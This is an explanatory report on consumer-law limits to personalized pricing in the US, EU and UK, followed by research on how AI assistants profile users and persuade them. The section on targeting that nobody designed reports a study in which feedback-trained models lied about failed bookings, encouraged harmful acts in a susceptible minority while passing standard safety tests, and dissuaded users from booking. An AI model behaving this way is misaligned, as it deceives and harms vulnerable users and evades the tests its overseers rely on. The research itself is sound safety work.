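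Supporters of restrictions sometimes claim more than the evidence shows. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said "you only stand to lose" when companies use your data to set prices. In the ZipRecruiter experiment, most customers would have paid less under personalized prices than under the company's most profitable single price, although customers as a group would have lost. The city council also cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. That would clearly exploit people's need, but the claim rests on one person's account.

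People also disagree about whether disclosure is enough. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for the FTC to limit harmful uses of personal data and for consumers to have meaningful control over how sellers use their information. The OECD's results suggest that notices alone will have little effect. But the FTC says it lacks the authority for a general ban, so stronger limits would have to come mainly from Congress, the states and cities.

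A local ban can affect prices elsewhere. Grace Gedye, a Consumer Reports analyst who worked on the New York City bill, told Smalley that companies that have to change their pricing for the city may make the change nationwide. That would be more likely for a website with one pricing system than for a supermarket chain that already sets different prices in each region.

Retailers may also challenge the bans under the First Amendment. Rakoff's reasoning would be of limited help in defending the bans, because he applied a test for laws that require sellers to disclose information. A ban on charging a price mainly regulates conduct, but the One Fair Price Act would also forbid sellers to advertise or publish personalized prices. If a court treated that as a restriction on speech, New York would have to meet a stricter test. A federal court has blocked part of a New York law on algorithms that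 set rents, and PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) describes the ruling as a complication for efforts to police automated pricing. That law covers a different practice, so the outcome of that case does not settle whether the bans will survive.

### A more expensive product shown first

Most of these laws regulate the price and leave the seller free to choose what to show each shopper. Suppose a grocer's website sells one coffee for $12 and another for $18. Its software predicts that a certain shopper will buy whatever comes first, so it lists the $18 coffee first for that shopper and the $12 coffee first for others. The shopper may spend $6 more because of the prediction, but each coffee's price is the same for everyone.

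New York's current law would not require a notice, because the grocer did not use personal data to set either coffee's price. The One Fair Price Act would not apply either, because it defines surveillance pricing as charging people different prices for the same goods or services. According to Greenberg Traurig, the bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey also concern the price of a product, and Smalley describes New York City's bill the same way.

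One Maryland rule covers more than prices. It bars food retailers and delivery services from using data about characteristics such as race or religion to offer, advertise or sell goods in a way that denies someone an advantage others receive. A grocer that used data on shoppers' religion to hide its cheapest coffee from some of them might break this rule even if it charged everyone the same prices. A prediction that a shopper tends to choose the first item would not normally count as data about a protected characteristic.

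Section 5 covers more than prices, so the FTC could act if the website misled the shopper. The FTC would have a fairly strong case if the grocer put the $18 coffee under a heading such as "best value for you" but had chosen it for its profit margin. Without such a claim, the FTC would have to show either that shoppers reasonably expect the order of products to serve their interests, or that they cannot reasonably avoid the harm when the cheaper coffee is a little further down the page.

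The same gap affects sales that depend on people's mistakes. The One Fair Price Act would probably stop the video service from giving a free month only to customers it expects to forget to cancel, because other customers would pay $12 for that month. But the service could give everyone the free month and send cancellation reminders only to those it expects to remember anyway. Every customer would face the same prices, and the service could still use its predictions to profit from those who forget.

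## What do EU and UK rules on exploiting consumers forbid?

European consumer law covers a seller's conduct in general as well as its prices. If a video service in the EU sent cancellation reminders only to customers who didn't need them, the practice would have to pass the general fairness test in the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* of 2005. The directive governs how businesses advertise and sell to consumers before, during and after a purchase. EU countries have written it into national law, and their own authorities and courts enforce it.

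### The general test

The directive lists some practices that are always unfair, such as falsely telling customers that an offer is about to end. It also prohibits misleading or aggressive practices. Any other practice can still be unfair if it meets the two conditions of a general clause.

The practice must be contrary to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest business in that field. It must also materially distort consumers' behavior, or be likely to. It does this if it noticeably weakens a person's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Such decisions include keeping a product or not using a contractual right, such as the right to cancel.

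A regulator could argue that an honest service wouldn't withhold reminders from the customers who need them. The service could reply that it has no duty to send reminders, that every customer saw the terms, and that a person who has forgotten a subscription hasn't decided anything. The general clause could support either argument.

Regulators usually judge a practice by how it affects the average consumer, who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Such a person might put the cancellation date in a calendar. But if a seller directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. This makes the free trial easier to challenge, because the service offered it only to people it expected to forget to cancel. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote in 2021 guidance that authorities can even judge a highly personalized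 practice from the perspective of the one person it targeted. The guidance does not bind courts.

A separate rule, Article 5(3), covers practices that reach everyone but are likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group. The directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. If the seller could reasonably have foreseen the effect on the group, authorities judge the practice by how it affects the group's average member. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, note that the Commission does not consider this list complete and would also consider a person's mood or situation. They argue against calling every online shopper vulnerable, because the category would then lose its legal meaning.

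### Undue influence

A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer, with or without a threat of force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities must consider, among other things, whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

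The florist who charges $10 more after a quarrel probably doesn't meet this standard, because a quarrel is unlikely to be grave enough. A hotel that raises its rate because it infers that a guest is traveling to a funeral comes closer, but a higher price may not be a form of pressure.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "undue influence" in 2019, in a case about the telephone company Orange Polska. Couriers brought contracts to customers' homes and waited while they signed. The Court held that undue influence requires a degree of pressure that forces the consumer's will. Waiting for a signature was not enough in itself, but a courier who warned that any delay would mean worse terms might be exerting undue influence. Software that quietly picks the best moment for an offer applies much less obvious pressure than such a warning.

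The Commission's guidance interprets undue influence more broadly, so that using a known weakness can qualify. In one of its examples, a company knows that a player has spent money on games of chance and targets that player with similar products. This knowledge gives the company power over the player. It is less clear that the company also applies pressure, and a court that followed the Orange Polska ruling closely might find that it does not.

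### Can the average consumer have biases?

The average consumer is supposed to be observant and circumspect, which does not sound like someone who forgets subscriptions or is swayed by how an offer is worded. The Court of Justice took up this problem in *Compass Banca* in November 2024. Hinrichs writes that scholars had eagerly awaited the case because many had come to doubt that the average-consumer concept suited digital markets.

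Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered this an aggressive practice, since customers could think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the loan and signing the insurance. The bank went to court, and the Italian judges asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational person of economic theory or someone with "bounded rationality", whose limited information and attention lead to errors.

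The scholarly blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law (2024) points out that the Court avoided both academic terms, but the Court held that authorities can take cognitive biases into account. Busch and colleagues quote its condition that it must be established that the bias is likely to affect a reasonably well-informed and careful person strongly enough to materially distort that person's behavior. A mere risk of bias is not enough. The Court also held that selling a loan and unrelated insurance together is not unfair in all circumstances. If an authority finds the practice unfair in a particular case, it can require a waiting period, unless a less restrictive measure would work.

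The ruling is most useful against sellers who rely on biases that nearly everyone has. An authority could point to the jump in cancellations when people's payment cards change as evidence that even careful people keep paying for things they no longer want. The ruling is less useful against a seller that targets one customer's weaknesses. There, an authority would probably need the rule about targeted groups, or a court willing to follow the Commission's guidance and consider the single person targeted.

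### The duty to disclose a personalized price

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has also required sellers to tell consumers when a price was personalized using automated decision-making. Sellers must do this before the consumer agrees to buy online, by phone or away from the seller's premises. The requirement does not cover dynamic pricing that is not personalized.

Like New York's notice, the disclosure does not have to include what data the seller used or whether the price went up or down. The duty does not cover purchases in a shop, so a florist could raise the price at the counter without mentioning it. It also excludes passenger transport, including airlines and ride-hailing companies, two industries where people most suspect personalized prices.

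Consumer authorities, led by those of Sweden and the Netherlands, found that the dating app Tinder was personalizing prices without telling its users. In 2024 Tinder agreed to tell users when it had used automated means to personalize a discount and why they were getting it, for example because they had shown no interest in the standard price, but it could keep offering the discounts.

Several EU equality directives prohibit sellers from using characteristics such as race, gender or religion to set prices, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing*. Forgetfulness and impatience are not protected characteristics, so a seller can generally use them to set prices.

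### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms, which store information from users and make it public. These include social networks and marketplaces, but not shops that sell only their own goods. Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are known as dark patterns.

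Article 25's ban does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. The directive covers nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, so the ban adds little to the law on ordinary shopping. If a grocer's website shows an $18 coffee first to a shopper who tends to buy whatever comes first, regulators would have to use the directive's general test, whether or not the website is a platform.

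The act's rules on advertising are more specific. Platforms cannot use profiling to target ads at a user they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. They also cannot target ads at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms must also tell users the main parameters used to select them for an ad, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

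These rules would do little to protect the Meta users who see more scam ads after clicking on one. A history of clicks on investment ads is not sensitive data under the act, even if it shows that a person is easy to deceive. Other duties in the act address scams, including the largest platforms' duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

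Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI. Two of its bans concern influence over people's behavior, and a company that violates either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a violation, an authority has to establish every element in that ban's column.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
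|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Materially distorts behavior by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts behavior |
| Resulting decision | One the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
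| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

A company can break these bans without meaning any harm, because the effect on behavior is enough. According to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans, the ban on manipulation can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody designed it to use them. But under the act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

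The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the practices discussed so far. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines its significance depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. A customer who forgets to cancel the free trial loses $60, which few people would call significant, but the same trial might take $6 million from 100,000 customers. Scale is also relevant under the guidelines, though it is uncertain whether an authority could count many small losses together as one significant harm.

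In one of the guidelines' examples of prohibited conduct, an AI system finds people in poor neighborhoods who are in desperate financial trouble and shows them ads for predatory loans. The system exploits their economic situation, and a ruinous loan is a significant harm.

Vulnerability also has a narrower meaning in the AI Act than in everyday speech. The guidelines accept that some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can count as a specific social or economic situation. They exclude loneliness and personal grievances, which anyone might experience. If an AI system exploited lonely people, an authority would generally have to use the ban on manipulation and prove that the system's techniques were manipulative or deceptive. A tendency to forget subscriptions would not count as a vulnerability either, unless it came from something like age or disability.

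Neither ban was written to replace consumer law, and a practice that falls short of significant harm can still be unfair under the 2005 directive. The authority then needs to show only that the practice was contrary to professional diligence and likely to change people's decisions.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country. The Commission explains in its proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that the directive predates personalization, subscription-based digital services and the "data and attention economy". The proposal keeps the directive's general tests and adds specific rules for digital markets. Breaking one of these rules would automatically be unfair, so an authority would not also have to apply the general clause.

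Four of its articles directly concern the use of behavioral models. The table compares them with existing law, based on the analysis in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

| Article | Existing law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3), vulnerable consumers | Mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment |
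| 10, manipulative interfaces | A ban for online platforms only, with large exceptions | A ban for every trader with an online interface, and a list of designs that are always unfair |
| 12, personalized ads | Platforms cannot use profiling to target known minors, or use sensitive data to target anyone | The same limits for other traders |
| 13, personalized prices | Sellers must disclose automated personalization | No prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to harm a person the trader knows to be a minor or vulnerable |

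Article 10 would make it easier to act against manipulative shops as well as platforms. It lists ten prohibited designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. Article 10 also has a general ban that covers other interfaces likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". An authority could use this ban against the grocer who puts the $18 coffee first, but it would have to show that the order changed what shoppers bought and went beyond ordinary salesmanship, such as a supermarket putting profitable products at eye level.

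Article 13 is the closest the EU has come to a ban on personalized prices, but it is much narrower than the American bans. For it to apply to the hotel that charges more to a guest on the way to a funeral, the hotel must have based the price on profiling, which it did. The guest's situation must be grave enough to impair their judgment, and bereavement probably is. The price must also be reasonably likely to cause harm. An extra €100 for the room might qualify, though the hotel could argue that harm has to mean more than a higher price. Finally, the hotel must have known "with reasonable certainty" that the guest was vulnerable.

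That last condition could be the hardest to prove. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that Articles 12 and 13 both use it, and that neither would require traders to process more personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The hotel knows about the funeral if the guest mentioned it when booking, but probably not if its software only estimates a 60% chance of one. The software might also have learned that people who book one night at short notice for several relatives will pay more, without any label for bereavement. It would then charge grieving families more, and the hotel could truthfully say it did not know they were grieving.

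Most people whose mistakes make money for sellers would not count as vulnerable. The video service may be quite sure that a customer will forget to cancel, but forgetting a subscription is neither a disability nor a grave misfortune. According to *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026), other parts of the proposal would make subscriptions easier to cancel, address unwanted renewals and stop free trials from becoming traps. These rules could help forgetful customers without anyone having to prove what the service knew about them.

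### A ban that the proposal leaves out

In its impact assessment of the policy options, the Commission preferred one that included a general ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 contains no such ban. It would stop a company from using health data to advertise diet pills to someone with an eating disorder. But it would not stop a lender from timing its ads for the evening when a person's behavior suggests they are desperate for money, because financial distress is not legally sensitive data. The lender might still break the rules on unfair or aggressive practices, or the AI Act if the loan caused significant harm, but those tests are harder for authorities to meet.

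Support for the broader ban also came from outside consumer groups. In a report for the think tank CERRE, Busch and colleagues recommended prohibiting ads that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, including temporary ones. CERRE members including Apple, TikTok, Snapchat and Temu supported the project but were not responsible for its conclusions. The European consumer organization BEUC wanted to go further and prohibit any personalization that exploits vulnerability. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) warns that companies trade profiles with labels such as "fragile senior".

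Industry groups had argued that rules on vulnerability would harm privacy. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) describes a meeting in Brussels where many participants feared that companies would have to collect or infer more information about people, including their health, to find out who was vulnerable at a given moment. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) calls the planned rules redundant and warns of "real privacy costs".

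The objection is strong against a duty to identify vulnerable people, and the Commission seems to have accepted it by adding the provision on extra data to Articles 12 and 13. It is much weaker against a ban on exploiting a vulnerability that a company has already inferred. A lender needs no new data to comply with such a ban, because it can simply not use signs of desperation to choose its audience. Compliance is harder when the lender's software relies on a model that nobody has labeled, because the lender might have to test the software on data about people's finances to find out whether it targets desperate people.

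### Supporters, critics and the next steps

In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the proposal, BEUC welcomed it as a source of clear limits for companies. Many large technology companies had opposed new rules. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already dealt with the harms. The Commission's 2024 review found that law only partly effective online, and Kitson cites the Commission's estimate that manipulative marketing appears on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps. Many of those practices are probably already illegal, so the companies may be right that the law covers them, but it has not prevented them.

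Enforcement may therefore matter as much as the new prohibitions. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It now relies on national authorities to do this. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed enforcement power is the main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

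Scholars and campaigners disagree about the new definition of vulnerability. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) praises Article 5(3) for recognizing that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, whatever their age or health. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". Exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how a person responds to a sales pitch even when it isn't a grave misfortune.

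Both have a point, because the effect of the change depends on how one reads the existing directive. Read literally, the directive's list does not cover circumstances such as bereavement, so the proposal extends it. But the Commission has been treating the list as open, and under that reading a tired or lonely person might already qualify. A court could read the new wording to mean that only serious circumstances count.

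Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, also objects that the proposal too often leaves people to protect themselves. For example, companies could keep many addictive features if they let users switch them off. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. The proposal has separate rules for personalized prices and dealings with AI agents, and they leave open whether it protects consumers well enough in these areas.

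The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to the proposal. Apparently, neither had taken a position by early December 2026. Both can amend it, so they could restore the missing ban or weaken Article 13. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

### The UK's rule on insurance renewals

The United Kingdom kept the substance of the 2005 directive when it left the EU, and has since moved it into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under that act, consumers can be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", which need not be grave. The Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

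The UK went beyond general standards for home and car insurance and controlled the price directly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, had found that many insurers attracted new customers with low prices, often below cost, and then raised the price at each renewal, which the industry called price walking. Insurers used models of who was likely to renew to decide how much they could raise prices. The FCA estimated that insurers were making high margins on 6 million policyholders in 2018, who would have saved £1.2 billion in total if they had paid the average price for their risk. About a third of the people paying high premiums showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as difficulty with financial matters.

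An insurer can make more money by charging a higher renewal price to customers it predicts will renew anyway. In an invented example, two customers are equally likely to make a claim and each costs the insurer £200 a year to cover. The insurer is choosing between renewal prices of £210 and £280. The first customer rarely compares prices and has a 95% chance of renewing at £210 and a 90% chance at £280. The insurer's expected profit is 0.95 × £10 = £9.50 at the lower price and 0.9 × £80 = £72 at the higher one. The second customer shops around every year and has a 90% chance of renewing at £210 but only a 10% chance at £280, so the expected profit is £9 at the lower price and £8 at the higher one. The insurer therefore charges the first customer £280 and the second £210.

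Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The comparison must use the same cover and sales channel, such as a particular price comparison website, and include any discount or gift for new customers. If an insurer would offer someone £210 as a new customer, it cannot charge them £280 to renew. It can still raise the price if the risk or the cost of claims goes up. Insurers must also make it easy to stop a policy from renewing automatically and report pricing data to the FCA.

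The FCA can compare two prices in the insurer's own system, without having to prove that a customer was vulnerable, that the insurer knew it, or that anyone made a mistake. A rule like this is easier to enforce than a general ban on exploiting inertia. Like Connecticut's notice, though, it needs an ordinary price for comparison, which insurers have because they quote prices to new customers every day.

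The rule also had a cost for people who switched every year. Insurers could offer them cheap first-year policies because they expected to profit from customers who stayed, as the competing banks do in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model. When the FCA announced the rule in 2021, it expected some of the cheapest deals to disappear but estimated that consumers overall would save £4.2 billion over ten years.

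In an evaluation published in 2025, the FCA found that the rule had largely ended price walking. The rule's effect on the average premium is harder to isolate, because it took effect shortly before a steep rise in the cost of repairs and claims, which made insurance more expensive for both new and existing customers. Less switching could mean that the rule is working, since people have less to gain from changing insurers when insurers no longer charge existing customers extra. But if fewer people compare prices, insurers have less reason to keep them low.

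The rule compares a customer's renewal price only with the price the same person would be quoted as a new customer. If an insurer can predict from other data that a new customer will not shop around, it may quote that person £280 and charge £280 again at renewal. The rule allows this because the two prices match, even though a neighbor with the same risk who shops around pays £210.

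## How well can an AI assistant model its user, and does that help it persuade?

An insurer has to infer whether a customer compares prices from their quotes and renewals. Someone who asks an AI assistant for help with a renewal may tell it that they hate shopping around and want it done by Friday. Most assistants run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. It can use whatever the user says, including moods and limits that a record of clicks barely shows.

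*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an assistant's profile of its user with the profiles that shops and social networks build. A platform's profile covers what a person does on that platform, usually in a numerical form that people can't read. An assistant's profile can be written in plain sentences and cover work, health, travel and shopping together.

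### What an assistant can learn

A language model does not remember earlier conversations by itself, so developers store notes about the user and add them to the model's instructions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built two such systems at Google DeepMind. One summarized each day's conversation for use the next day. The other turned a long survey into a description of the person, for example by rewriting a high score on one psychological scale as "likes mental challenges".

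Commercial assistants can also use data from other apps and instructions in which users describe themselves. An assistant that can read someone's email might learn about a funeral that a hotel's pricing software could only guess at.

In the DeepMind experiment, 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than the assistant's knowledge of them on how competent, useful and close it seemed. Personalization did affect how people shared information and took advice, and the two systems had different effects.

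Assistants can also infer things users have not mentioned. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), language models can infer personal attributes from online posts at a fraction of the cost of human analysts. They can even do it from the ads a person sees, because an ad platform chooses those ads using its own predictions about that person.

### A picture of the user inside the model

An assistant may also respond to a user's traits without a written profile. A language model represents the text of a conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user's traits in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early chatbot model from Meta.

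Researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a known age, gender, education or social class. After each conversation, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from a weighted sum of the activations. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations they had not seen.

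Chen and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the answers would change. The chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers shifted its activations toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. This is steering, although no seller stood to gain.

Their dashboard showed users the chatbot's apparent guesses about them and let users change them. In a test with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation, though they were less accurate for women than for men. One participant who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day trip after setting the dashboard to low socioeconomic status.

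Later work has made such tools easier to build. *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, uses "persona vectors", directions in the activations that researchers can find with less data and without training a classifier. But a probe's high accuracy doesn't by itself establish that a model has formed a picture of its user. If a user mentions homework and a teacher, a program that only counts words can guess that the user is a child. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore compares each probe with what the text alone would predict. Garg applied this test to four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the claim that they represent their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

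The experiments that changed the activations are better evidence, because the model's answers changed too. But shifting the activations toward "low status" might make the model write about cheap things in general, whoever the user is.

This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who hopes to audit an assistant by reading its activations. It matters less to the user, who isn't told about the direct flight whether the assistant classified them or only reacted to their wording. Chen and colleagues also looked only for broad demographic traits. A seller would care more about a user's willingness to pay or tendency to forget subscriptions, and a probe for social class is at best a rough guide to either.

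### Targeting that nobody designed

Developers refine a language model by rewarding the replies they want more of. One cheap source of rewards is user feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models instead of real people to play the users and rate the replies. They trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

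Researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds, it learned to deceive and manipulate users. When a booking tool failed, it told the user the booking had gone through. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy setting to 2%. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and kept giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even without being told that the 2% were gullible, so other clues were enough.

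An invented example shows how such a small group can affect training. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Sober advice gets a thumbs-up from 30% of them and 80% of the others, while encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of them and 10% of the others. Giving everyone sober advice earns 6 + 784 = 790 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone earns 18 + 98 = 116. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the others sober advice earns 18 + 784 = 802. Training therefore pushes the model toward the last policy if something in the conversation indicates who is susceptible.

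Similarly, by predicting clicks, Meta's ad system seems to have found people who respond to scams. If a developer rewarded an assistant for completed purchases, the assistant could learn to recognize buyers who overrate what they buy, though Williams and colleagues did not test this.

The safeguards tested were only partly effective. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

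Ordinary safety tests also missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as it had before training. A test with typical users is unlikely to include the cues that set off the behavior.

Williams and colleagues got similar results from Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards. The simulated users may also have been easier to tell apart than real ones. A separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite, offers some support. In it, training on people's ratings produced models that misled the raters.

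*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, and that OpenAI's disclosures in 2025 drew attention to sycophancy as a risk. But a sycophantic assistant may flatter everyone, and nobody appears to have published evidence that an assistant in public use has learned to single out susceptible people.

### Does a profile make an assistant more persuasive?

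Knowing the audience helps a persuader only if different people respond best to different messages. If one argument moves everyone by 10 points on a 100-point scale and another moves everyone by 8, the persuader should use the first on everybody and doesn't need a profile. But suppose the first argument moves half the audience by 10 points and the other half by 6, and the second does the reverse. Matching the argument to the person then raises the average effect from 8 points to 10.

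Early experiments with written messages gave conflicting results on how much personalization helps persuasion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (1,788 participants in total) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stood by their finding that matching political messages to demographic details did not make them more persuasive, but expected that other methods might work better.

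In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question live online for about ten minutes, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Half the opponents of each kind received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

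The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant. It shows the change in the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
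| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4% of the time. Isolating the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them, so this figure, though often cited as proof, doesn't establish that personal details make AI more persuasive.

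The original article also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim in September because of a calculation error. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds of persuading by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with either no benefit from personal data or a very large one.

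*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise answer from a much larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. The researchers trained other models on such data together with nine demographic and political facts about each person, or used the data to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

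On average, personal data added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using the data added more than 1 point. The next table compares this with other ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using data about the person | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
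| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and personal data increased that effect by roughly 5%. Choosing among drafts also added little, about 0.6 points, for commercial models that their developers had already refined heavily.

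### Persuasion without a profile

Personal data also does not explain why AI can beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

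The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers did. Its instructions were to provide information, and the experiments did not compare an AI that had a profile of the person with one that didn't.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

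These findings suggest why personal data might have mattered more in the GPT-4 debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When there is room for only one argument, picking the right one is important. An assistant that makes 37 claims can cover several lines of argument, and one of them may appeal to the listener even if the assistant could not predict which. The expert study mentions this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive, but does not test it.

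The results also conflict less than they appear to. The GPT-4 study has a wide margin of error, and its odds on a five-point scale do not convert directly into points on a 100-point scale. In both studies, models without a profile could still read what the person wrote during the conversation. The experiments therefore measured how much a profile added to the conversation, which would be little if people revealed the relevant information as they talked.

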